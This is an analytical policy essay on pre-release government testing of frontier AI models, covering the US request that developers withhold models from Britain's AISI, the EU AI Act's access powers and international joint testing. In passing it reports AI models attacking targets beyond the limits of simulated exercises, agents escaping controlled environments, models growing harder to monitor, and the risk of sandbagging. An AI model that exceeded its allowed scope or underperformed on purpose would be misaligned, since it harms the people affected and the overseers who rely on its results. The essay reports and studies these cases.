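Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved US organisations without letting AISI test it first. On the same day it released Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, for general use. Anthropic described both as its strongest models yet for cyber tasks, so by the security argument, a home government should see models like these first.

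Mythos 5.1 also deserved outside scrutiny. Anthropic had recently raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cyber tests. The non-profit METR examined Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that it posed a low risk of speeding up AI research. However, METR is not a government body with its own network defenders to warn.

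The Financial Times broke the story about a week after the release and reported that comparable US organisations had received access. According to Ticong, the newspaper's sources described concern in Whitehall and inside AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. Its spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had, only the week before, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

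A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply, as Stan noted.

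ONCD almost certainly made the request, since officials of both governments described it. But they spoke anonymously, and the American official is the only source for the stated motive.

It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it so far, and Butcher wrote that a White House order had prompted the company's decision. But Butcher dated the order to September, and Anthropic must have settled its plans for a 1 September launch before then. The government could have made the request privately in August, or Anthropic could have held the model back for its own reasons and received the request later. Butcher's word "order" is also stronger than Politico's "asked".

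The best evidence on the record is Anthropic's announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. This suggests the government had some say over foreign access from the start, but the announcement doesn't mention AISI.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan, describing the Politico report, names only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly may have counted the same refusal twice.

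### Was this the policy for every new model?

The American official told Politico that US-first review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to accept as stated, because AISI tested three American models before their release in 2024. But President Biden was in office then, and the official may have meant only the current administration.

But the claim has problems even for 2026, because AISI probably started testing Mythos 5 before Trump signed the executive order. AISI had early versions of the model before partners received it in June. By RUSI's dates, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, only a week after the signing.

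GPT-6 Astra is a harder case to explain, because OpenAI released it within days of Mythos 5.1 and gave AISI sensitive access to it in the same period in which another American company kept AISI out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that AISI tested the model before its public release, with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of a simulated exercise, and found that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

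None of this shows that AISI tested any model before US agencies did in 2026. US agencies may have finished testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI began, so the official's claim could be true if it was about the order of testing. It can't be true if it meant that AISI had always waited until after release. ONCD would also have had little reason to ask two companies to follow such a policy in September if every company already did. More likely, the official was describing a preference that the administration had begun to press on companies that summer.

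The difference between the two companies may also be due to timing, if ONCD made its request after AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra. Or Anthropic may have felt more exposed than OpenAI because its models had been blocked in June. Neither company has said which explanation is correct.

AISI eventually got to use Mythos 5.1, since it included the model in its later comparison of unauthorised attacks, but its findings came too late to change the launch.

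### AISI's access since October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

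Neither account mentions a published decision or any conditions. There could still be private conditions, such as that AISI must always start after the Americans or show them its results first. A promise recorded only in a newspaper report is also easy to withdraw before the next launch.

Events in November are better evidence that the reversal was real. According to Constantin, AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. The test used a new practice network called Zero Energy, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. The model broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that its testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The test does show that OpenAI was again willing to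 give a foreign government a version of its best model without those safeguards in the week before launch.

AISI almost certainly had Anthropic's next model before release as well. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card published two days later, lists a section on AISI's testing. AISI could hardly have tested the model and got its results into the card in two days. Anthropic also described access differently for this release. It had at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, with plans to add international partners later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) instead invited organisations to apply through its verification programmes.

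In September The Next Web suggested watching Anthropic's next frontier launch to see whether the company had made an exception or adopted a policy. By that standard, Mythos 5.1 looks like an exception. McBride predicted that it was only the start, and wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Two launches are too few to prove him wrong, especially since the White House could make the same request again.

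It is also unclear whether the Americans went first in the November tests. If they did, the case would help the argument for letting the home government test first, because AISI still had time to do serious work.

### What a delay costs an ally

First access can become sole access through scheduling alone. Suppose US agencies take the full 30 days that the executive order allows, and the developer plans to release the model to partners on the day they finish. If AISI has to wait its turn, it will get no time before release, even though nobody has forbidden the company to share the model. Few developers will want to postpone the launch to make room for AISI. Giving it the four days that its cyber team had in November would move the launch to about day 34, and giving it three weeks would move the launch past day 50.

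How much an ally loses by starting late depends on why it is testing. If it wants to warn its own organisations, a few days matter little. AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December, two weeks after the public launch, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. British officials presumably knew the results by mid-November and could have warned the most important networks privately. If AISI had started three days later, most of the public would have received the same warning at about the same time. Attackers with a released model must also get past its safeguards, which gives defenders some extra time.

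The other purpose is to get faults fixed before launch, and a week can matter a great deal for that. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) sets out the timetable. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. The main problem was that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November and supplied one that refused every such request.

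That took about 11 days, from first access to new versions. A tester who started on 10 November, as AISI's cyber team did, and took as long would have reached that point on 21 November, four days after the launch. The versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so a late fix would probably have done little harm. If the flaw had been in the full safeguards, customers could have exploited it from launch day.

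A delay of days is therefore a minor problem for warnings but can be a serious one for fixes. The developer can shorten the delay by letting AISI start with biology or safeguards while US agencies test hacking ability, or by letting both governments test at once, as they did in 2024. The second option gives up the American head start on patching, but US agencies would still get a longer test if they began a week or two earlier.

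Sole American access would harm an ally much more than letting US agencies test first. Britain would have to rely on whatever Washington chose to share about a model that people could use against British networks, and it couldn't easily check whether the Americans had missed something. The benefit to the United States would also be less clear. Once US agencies have patched their systems, keeping AISI out no longer protects those systems, though it may still limit leaks or give Washington something to bargain with.

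Any head start is also temporary. Chatham House argues that restricting valuable technology will not fully stop it from spreading, and that restrictions just before release do not slow development at the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 the same day CNBC reported on the partner lists. Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, responded that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". One benchmark doesn't show that the models were equally good at hacking. But if comparable models reach rivals within months, the US gains more from patching in the first few weeks than from making an ally wait longer.

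A developer could accept most of the American case and still let AISI test its models. It could give US agencies exclusive access to a model that is good at hacking for a fixed number of days, and set AISI's start date in advance. The White House would have to agree to that date, and without a published rule, the company may have to negotiate it again for every model.

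## The case for access as a condition of sale

AISI sees a new American model only if the developer agrees and, as the events of September 2026 showed, the White House doesn't object. The EU claims access as a condition of sale. A company that sells a model in Europe must answer to the European regulator, just as a Japanese carmaker must meet European safety rules to sell cars in Germany. The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based outside the EU, according to the amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

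As with British testing, the main argument is that people outside the United States bear some of the risk but can't vote out the American officials who tested the model. Another is that the developer can sell to about 450 million people in return for access.

The comparison with cars or medicines is only partly right. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's core follows Europe's product-safety law, but that lawmakers drafted the rules on general-purpose models later and departed from that framework. A new medicine or type of car needs official approval before anyone can sell it in the EU, but an AI model does not. The developer assesses the risks itself and launches when it is ready, and the AI Office may check its work afterwards.

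Few other governments have copied the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the twenty had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose model by name. A bill in Chile would make evaluations mandatory, but it has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

### From a request for documents to a fine

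The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request the technical documentation that every provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It doesn't need evidence that the company has broken a rule. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation.

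Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so if the documents were not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The computing power used in training mainly determines which models are in this group, but the Commission can add others because of their abilities, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS.

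An investigation of systemic risk will often start with a warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre, a reporter at Agence Europe. Before it evaluates a model, it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

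The Act mentions access through an API, the interface that lets other software query a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, goes further. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also make the company stop logging what the testers do, if the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it.

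On paper, this is more access than AISI is publicly known to have received from any developer of closed models. There is a good technical reason for some of it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued in April that testers who can only query a model will miss some systemic risks. It cited METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, where METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have performed badly on purpose without METR noticing.

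The Commission can delegate the work to independent experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is a sensible safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers regularly hire them.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for intentional or negligent violations, which include refusing access to a model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

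Before any of this, the July regulation also lets the Commission stop the company from offering the model in the EU as an emergency measure, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. Many developers would probably fear this more than a fine, because they would start losing sales at once, while a fine comes only after a long procedure.

### Can the EU test a model before it goes on sale?

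When the powers took effect in August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The Act only weakly supports this reading. Article 92 doesn't specify when an evaluation may take place, but the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes Articles 91 to 93 as powers of supervision after a product reaches the market.

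Some lawyers and researchers read the exemption more narrowly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act may apply once a company uses a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output, even if nobody outside the company can buy it. The question became urgent after the hacking incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in the summer of 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which supports his argument, but a company could reply that it never meant to test in the real world.

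The AI Office could probably defend a demand for access to a model that had escaped and attacked a European company, but it would have much more trouble defending one for an ordinary model awaiting launch. Even the emergency power to keep a model off the market requires an apparent breach of the Act, and most of a developer's duties for a model begin only when it goes on the market.

Release to selected partners is a harder case. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. Supplying one European bank might therefore be enough. CMS thought it unclear whether the EU had any authority over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. It was uncertain whether the Act would apply if Anthropic blocked users in the EU but somebody elsewhere used the model to hack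 European systems.

However, Anthropic's later releases may have given the AI Office a way around this problem. If Europeans can buy Fable 5.1, the general-use version of Mythos 5.1, the AI Office could argue that the underlying model is already on the EU market. It could then ask for the version without Fable 5.1's safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's employees have it. No court has ruled on this argument, and Anthropic could object that the two products carry different risks. But the argument suggests that the AI Office had at least a plausible legal claim to Mythos 5.1 from the day of its release.

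### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers part of the period before launch that Article 92 probably misses. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply with the Act, and Anthropic has done so. CMS explains that signatories must complete a full assessment of systemic risk two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

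The Code also asks signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. Exceptions apply, for example, if the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searches early and can't find a suitable evaluator. Signatories report the results to the AI Office in a "Model Report", which describes the model, its risks and the measures taken against them. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how qualified and independent evaluators should be.

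But the developer chooses the evaluator, so an American company could satisfy this part of the Code by hiring an American non-profit. The AI Office would then read about the tests without having used the model. The EU gets much less from this than AISI gets from a voluntary test, though the developer also has less to worry about.

### The wait for Mythos

European institutions had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, the model that concerned them most, for most of 2026. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found weaknesses in software used by European banks and governments, according to The Next Web. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to get ENISA access. Anthropic turned down an invitation to a parliamentary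 hearing that month, citing short notice.

OpenAI was more forthcoming. In May, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the company's talks with the Commission, offered access to its new cyber model, IAPP reported. He also said that OpenAI had begun contacting member states. At the hearing that Anthropic missed, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, played down the harm from not having Mythos, saying that companies were already finding and patching flaws with less sophisticated models.

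On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. News reports put the wait at anything from three to five months, mainly because they count from different events:

| Counting from | Length of the wait |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April | Five months |
| The first talks, which had begun by 6 May | At least four months |
| Anthropic's offer to ENISA at the end of May | A little over three months |
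| The release of Mythos 5 to partners in June | Three months |

Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that negotiations began in late May. This must mean the talks about ENISA, because Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the Parliament on 6 May that earlier discussions with Anthropic had not produced access. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May. Anthropic made its offer by the end of that weekend.

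Some reports treated Anthropic's offer to ENISA as if the agency already had access. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a comment from a Brussels think tank, listed ENISA in mid-June among the organisations that already had Mythos. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official who confirmed that the agency had no active access.

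Anthropic was not responsible for all of the delay. After Anthropic offered access, the EU still had to set up a secure way for ENISA to use the model. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quoted a source who said the immediate priority was to agree on the terms of access. The two sides also argued for months about what ENISA would get. Then the US restrictions in June took the model offline. When they ended on 30 June, Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, so ENISA might have had to wait even if it had been ready. The published accounts don't establish how much each problem contributed to the delay.

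The access ENISA finally received was also limited. The agency may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web, neither Anthropic nor the Commission has explained which configuration ENISA is testing, so outsiders don't know whether the safeguards are on. OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had earlier given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber.

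Both companies gave this access voluntarily and ENISA has no powers under Article 92, so it is doubtful that the access was an early example of the AI Act at work, as The Next Web presented it. The prospect of enforcement may still have helped, since Anthropic knew in May that the Commission would soon be able to demand its models. But OpenAI faced the same law and offered access sooner, so the law can't explain the difference between them.

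### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

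OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

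So far, all of this has been paperwork. The AI Office has not announced any demand for access to a model under Article 92. In November, an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the office to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also worried that the EU relies too heavily on developers' self-reporting.

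A staff shortage may be one reason for the slow start. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told the Parliament in June that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. This considerable increase still leaves the EU with fewer specialists than AISI, and those specialists must also read documents from dozens of companies.

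### Objections and the Commission's replies

Developers worry most about losing their secrets. The July regulation lets the Commission ask for the weights and switch off the logs, and a company can't easily notice a theft if it can't see what testers are doing. The Commission answers that access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Its experts must keep what they see confidential, as Article 78 of the Act requires, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. A company can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise.

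These are reasonable legal protections, but they don't make a stolen model easier to recover. The Commission would reduce the risk more by testing on the developer's own machines whenever it can. According to Techzine, it is also planning a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, and hopes to have the platform ready by the end of 2026. Until that platform has a track record, a developer has good reason to resist handing over weights.

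Article 92 limits a second worry, that secrets shared with Brussels will reach all 27 member governments. The AI Office has to consult the member states through the AI Board before an evaluation, but the article gives the Board no right to use the model or receive its weights. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, so a developer doesn't face 27 separate demands. OpenAI, at least, was willing to approach member states directly about its cyber model, so it can't have considered all contact with them unacceptable.

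The US government objects to EU digital rules more broadly and increasingly treats them as a trade issue. In August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory against American companies. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. It also maintains that its rules don't single out American companies, and Virkkunen said that the first information requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The law's wording doesn't single them out, but American companies will bear most of the burden because most of the leading developers are American.

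The EU has made some concessions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems were postponed until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. But the EU let its powers over general-purpose models start on schedule, which suggests it considered them more important. American complaints have mostly concerned EU rules in general. A formal demand for the weights of an American model would probably provoke a much stronger reaction, which may be another reason the AI Office has started with questionnaires.

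Companies could also withhold models from Europe. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. A large developer is unlikely to give up all its European customers to avoid a test, since it would lose far more revenue than the test costs. But it could easily withhold one risky model, especially one it planned to offer only to selected partners. Europe would then have neither the product nor a clear right to test it, while hackers elsewhere might still use the model against European networks. The Commission argues that clear rules make people and businesses more confident in AI. That may persuade a company that depends on mass-market sales, but it gives a developer little reason to release a model that would have few European customers anyway.

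### If the home government forbids it

The US restrictions of June 2026 on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered even Anthropic's employees outside the United States, and Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. The AI Office had no enforcement powers yet, but if it had been able to demand access that month, Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking American export law and risking a European fine. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, which could punish it far more severely.

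The Commission would then have had few good options. It could have tried to fine Anthropic, but the company would have argued that it had no lawful way to comply, and nobody knows whether a European court would have accepted that argument. It could also have banned the models from the EU market, but the American order had already removed them. A legal right to access is of little use when the developer's home government formally prohibits that access.

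Making access a condition of sale helps considerably more against an informal request, such as the one ONCD made to OpenAI and Anthropic in September, than against a formal order. AISI had no legal claim that the companies could cite in reply. If the White House made the same request about the AI Office and a model already on sale in Europe, a developer could answer that refusing the Europeans would break the law and might cost it 3% of its turnover. The US government would then have to withdraw the request or issue a formal order, which it would have to justify publicly and the company could challenge in court.

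A conflict could easily arise over the type of access. If the US government lets a company sell a model to Europeans, it has little reason to stop European officials from typing questions into it. But it could allow sales and still forbid the company to hand over the weights or a version without safeguards. The AI Office could then ask for less, since its regulation ties access to the purpose of the evaluation. Its test would be weaker, but still better than one an ordinary customer could run.

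The Commission has so far relied on diplomacy. In June it said it was stepping up discussions with partners, including the United States, about access to powerful models. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Anthropic appeared before a European Parliament committee on 14 July to discuss American control over such access. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the Commission renewed its push for global AI rules, although its president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned that this would take time. Without an agreement, the EU's best claim is to access to models that Europeans can already buy. Its claim is much weaker for restricted models with strong hacking abilities, which its cybersecurity officials most want to test.

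## The case for one test that other governments accept

If Britain and the EU may test an American model, Japan, Canada and Korea can reasonably ask to do the same. Developers had raised this problem by April 2024, when Politico reported on AISI's difficulty in getting unreleased models from the leading companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies can't be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute.

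The Bletchley agreement of 2023 gave the complaint some basis. It envisaged tests of new models by agencies in ten countries and the EU, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025 was demanding even with one tester working mainly on one subject. The risk of leaks also grows with the number of testers. If each had a 1% chance of leaking something serious in a year, the chance of at least one leak among eleven testers would be about 10%. Nobody knows the real figures, and some governments surely guard secrets better than others.

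So far, the best-documented cases of special access involve only the US, Britain and the EU. But a company planning for the next few years has reason to want a limit on how many governments test its models. The usual proposal is that one government tests a model and the others rely on its results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told G7 leaders that the world needs an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", SecurityWeek reported.

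### What it means to accept a test

Governments can rely on each other's tests to very different degrees. In the least demanding arrangement, one government shares its test report with another, which decides what to make of it. The US and Britain did this in 2024 after running "separate but complementary tests" of a Claude model, as AISI put it in a statement quoted in MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This did not spare the developer a second test, because both governments had tested the model.

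Governments can also share methods by agreeing on which tasks to set, how to prompt the model and how to score its answers. This makes each test cheaper to design and its scores easier to compare across countries, but every government may still want to run its own test.

Only formal mutual recognition directly addresses Clegg's complaint. Under such an arrangement, a government promises in advance to accept another government's test result, within stated limits, instead of running its own test. No published agreement does this for frontier models.

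Even recognition would solve only part of the problem of leaks, because fewer governments would handle the model but just as many might hold the findings. If CAISI tested a model and sent its full report to ten allies, eleven governments would have a list of working jailbreaks, whatever secrecy duties came with it. CAISI could send only a grade instead, but the allies would then have to trust that the grade was right.

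### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the obvious group to develop a shared test. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

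American, British and Singaporean teams ran the first joint exercise in the weeks before the launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already published for anyone to download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that they chose some very easy tests, including school maths problems, to see whether the three teams would get the same answer, but at first their answers differed.

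| Team | School maths | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before a correction) | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The gap in maths came from trivial differences in the teams' software. The programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways and cut the model off at different lengths. The teams discovered this by exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together.

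The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Both approaches are reasonable. A government that wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model should probably do what the Americans did, but the result may be a poor guide to ordinary use. If expert teams can differ by more than nine points on a public reading test, a foreign score for hacking ability is of little use without a detailed account of how the testers got it.

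The second exercise, in February 2025, came closer to having a lead evaluator. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and institutes elsewhere checked the answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of those in English.

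A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on hacking. British, EU and Australian testers ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of hacking challenges. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that results varied a good deal by chance. On the easier set of 79 challenges, the testers gave each model ten attempts per challenge. Model E solved 49% of the challenges in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so for 57%. A government that saw only one attempt could easily have misjudged whether a model was able to solve a particular challenge.

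The two published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when testers increased the randomness of its output, while Model F was hardly affected. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that Model F did worse. Seah and colleagues' full report gives the same result in several places, so the labels are probably swapped in the summary. The error is harmless here, but officials in a country that took no part would most likely have read the summary.

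None of the three exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model. The US took no part in the second or third, although the testers used CAISI's software for one set of hacking challenges.

### The network since its change of name

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had both dropped from their own names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

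The US remains a member of the network and strongly influences its methods. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the members' points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network's first shared guidance, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, builds on a NIST document.

That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers, and is written for evaluators who use existing question sets. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, or how to interpret results. Most of what AISI did with Mythos 5 would therefore fall outside it. The network's members plan to work on agents next,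 according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The members also haven't settled what to tell each other. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists this as unresolved. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as jailbreaks and test questions on weapons or hacking. This rule is sensible for publication, but a government that relied on someone else's test would need to see much of that material to judge whether the test was any good.

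Two members, Britain and Canada, have separately gone further. In October 2026 they agreed to share information about the risks of frontier models and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Two close allies will probably find it easier to agree on sensitive results than a group of ten would.

### The Paris Call

The newest international commitment on outside testing is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The developers that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators". But the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) limits this to cases "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and says the support should be appropriate and consistent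 with existing arrangements. A developer could probably refuse any request for testing without clearly breaking this promise.

The signatories' joint commitments would do more to support a shared test. They agreed to establish a common evaluation framework, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also recognised that the network could help make methods and results comparable. One clause commits them to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so one country could adopt another's standards. However, adopting a country's standards does not mean accepting its test results, and no signatory promised not to repeat a test.

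Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Without the US, the signatories can't commit CAISI, the most obvious lead evaluator for American models, to anything.

It is less clear who did sign. Stanciuc counts six countries, while the Dutch government lists nine, including Britain and Japan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reported that the declaration was open to new signatories, so some countries may have joined late.

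### How the Common Criteria work

Governments have faced a similar problem with security products. In the 1990s, a company that sold a firewall or an operating system to several governments could face separate evaluations under different rules. The US, Canada and several European countries merged their rules into a standard called the Common Criteria, and in 1998 some of them agreed to recognise each other's certificates. That agreement now has about thirty members.

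The manufacturer states what its product should protect against and pays a licensed laboratory to check that it does. A national body, run in the US by the NSA, supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate, which the other members accept without repeating the work. Members periodically inspect each other's national bodies. Some members accept certificates but issue none. Britain joined this group in 2019, so even a government with a lot of expertise may be content to leave routine testing to others.

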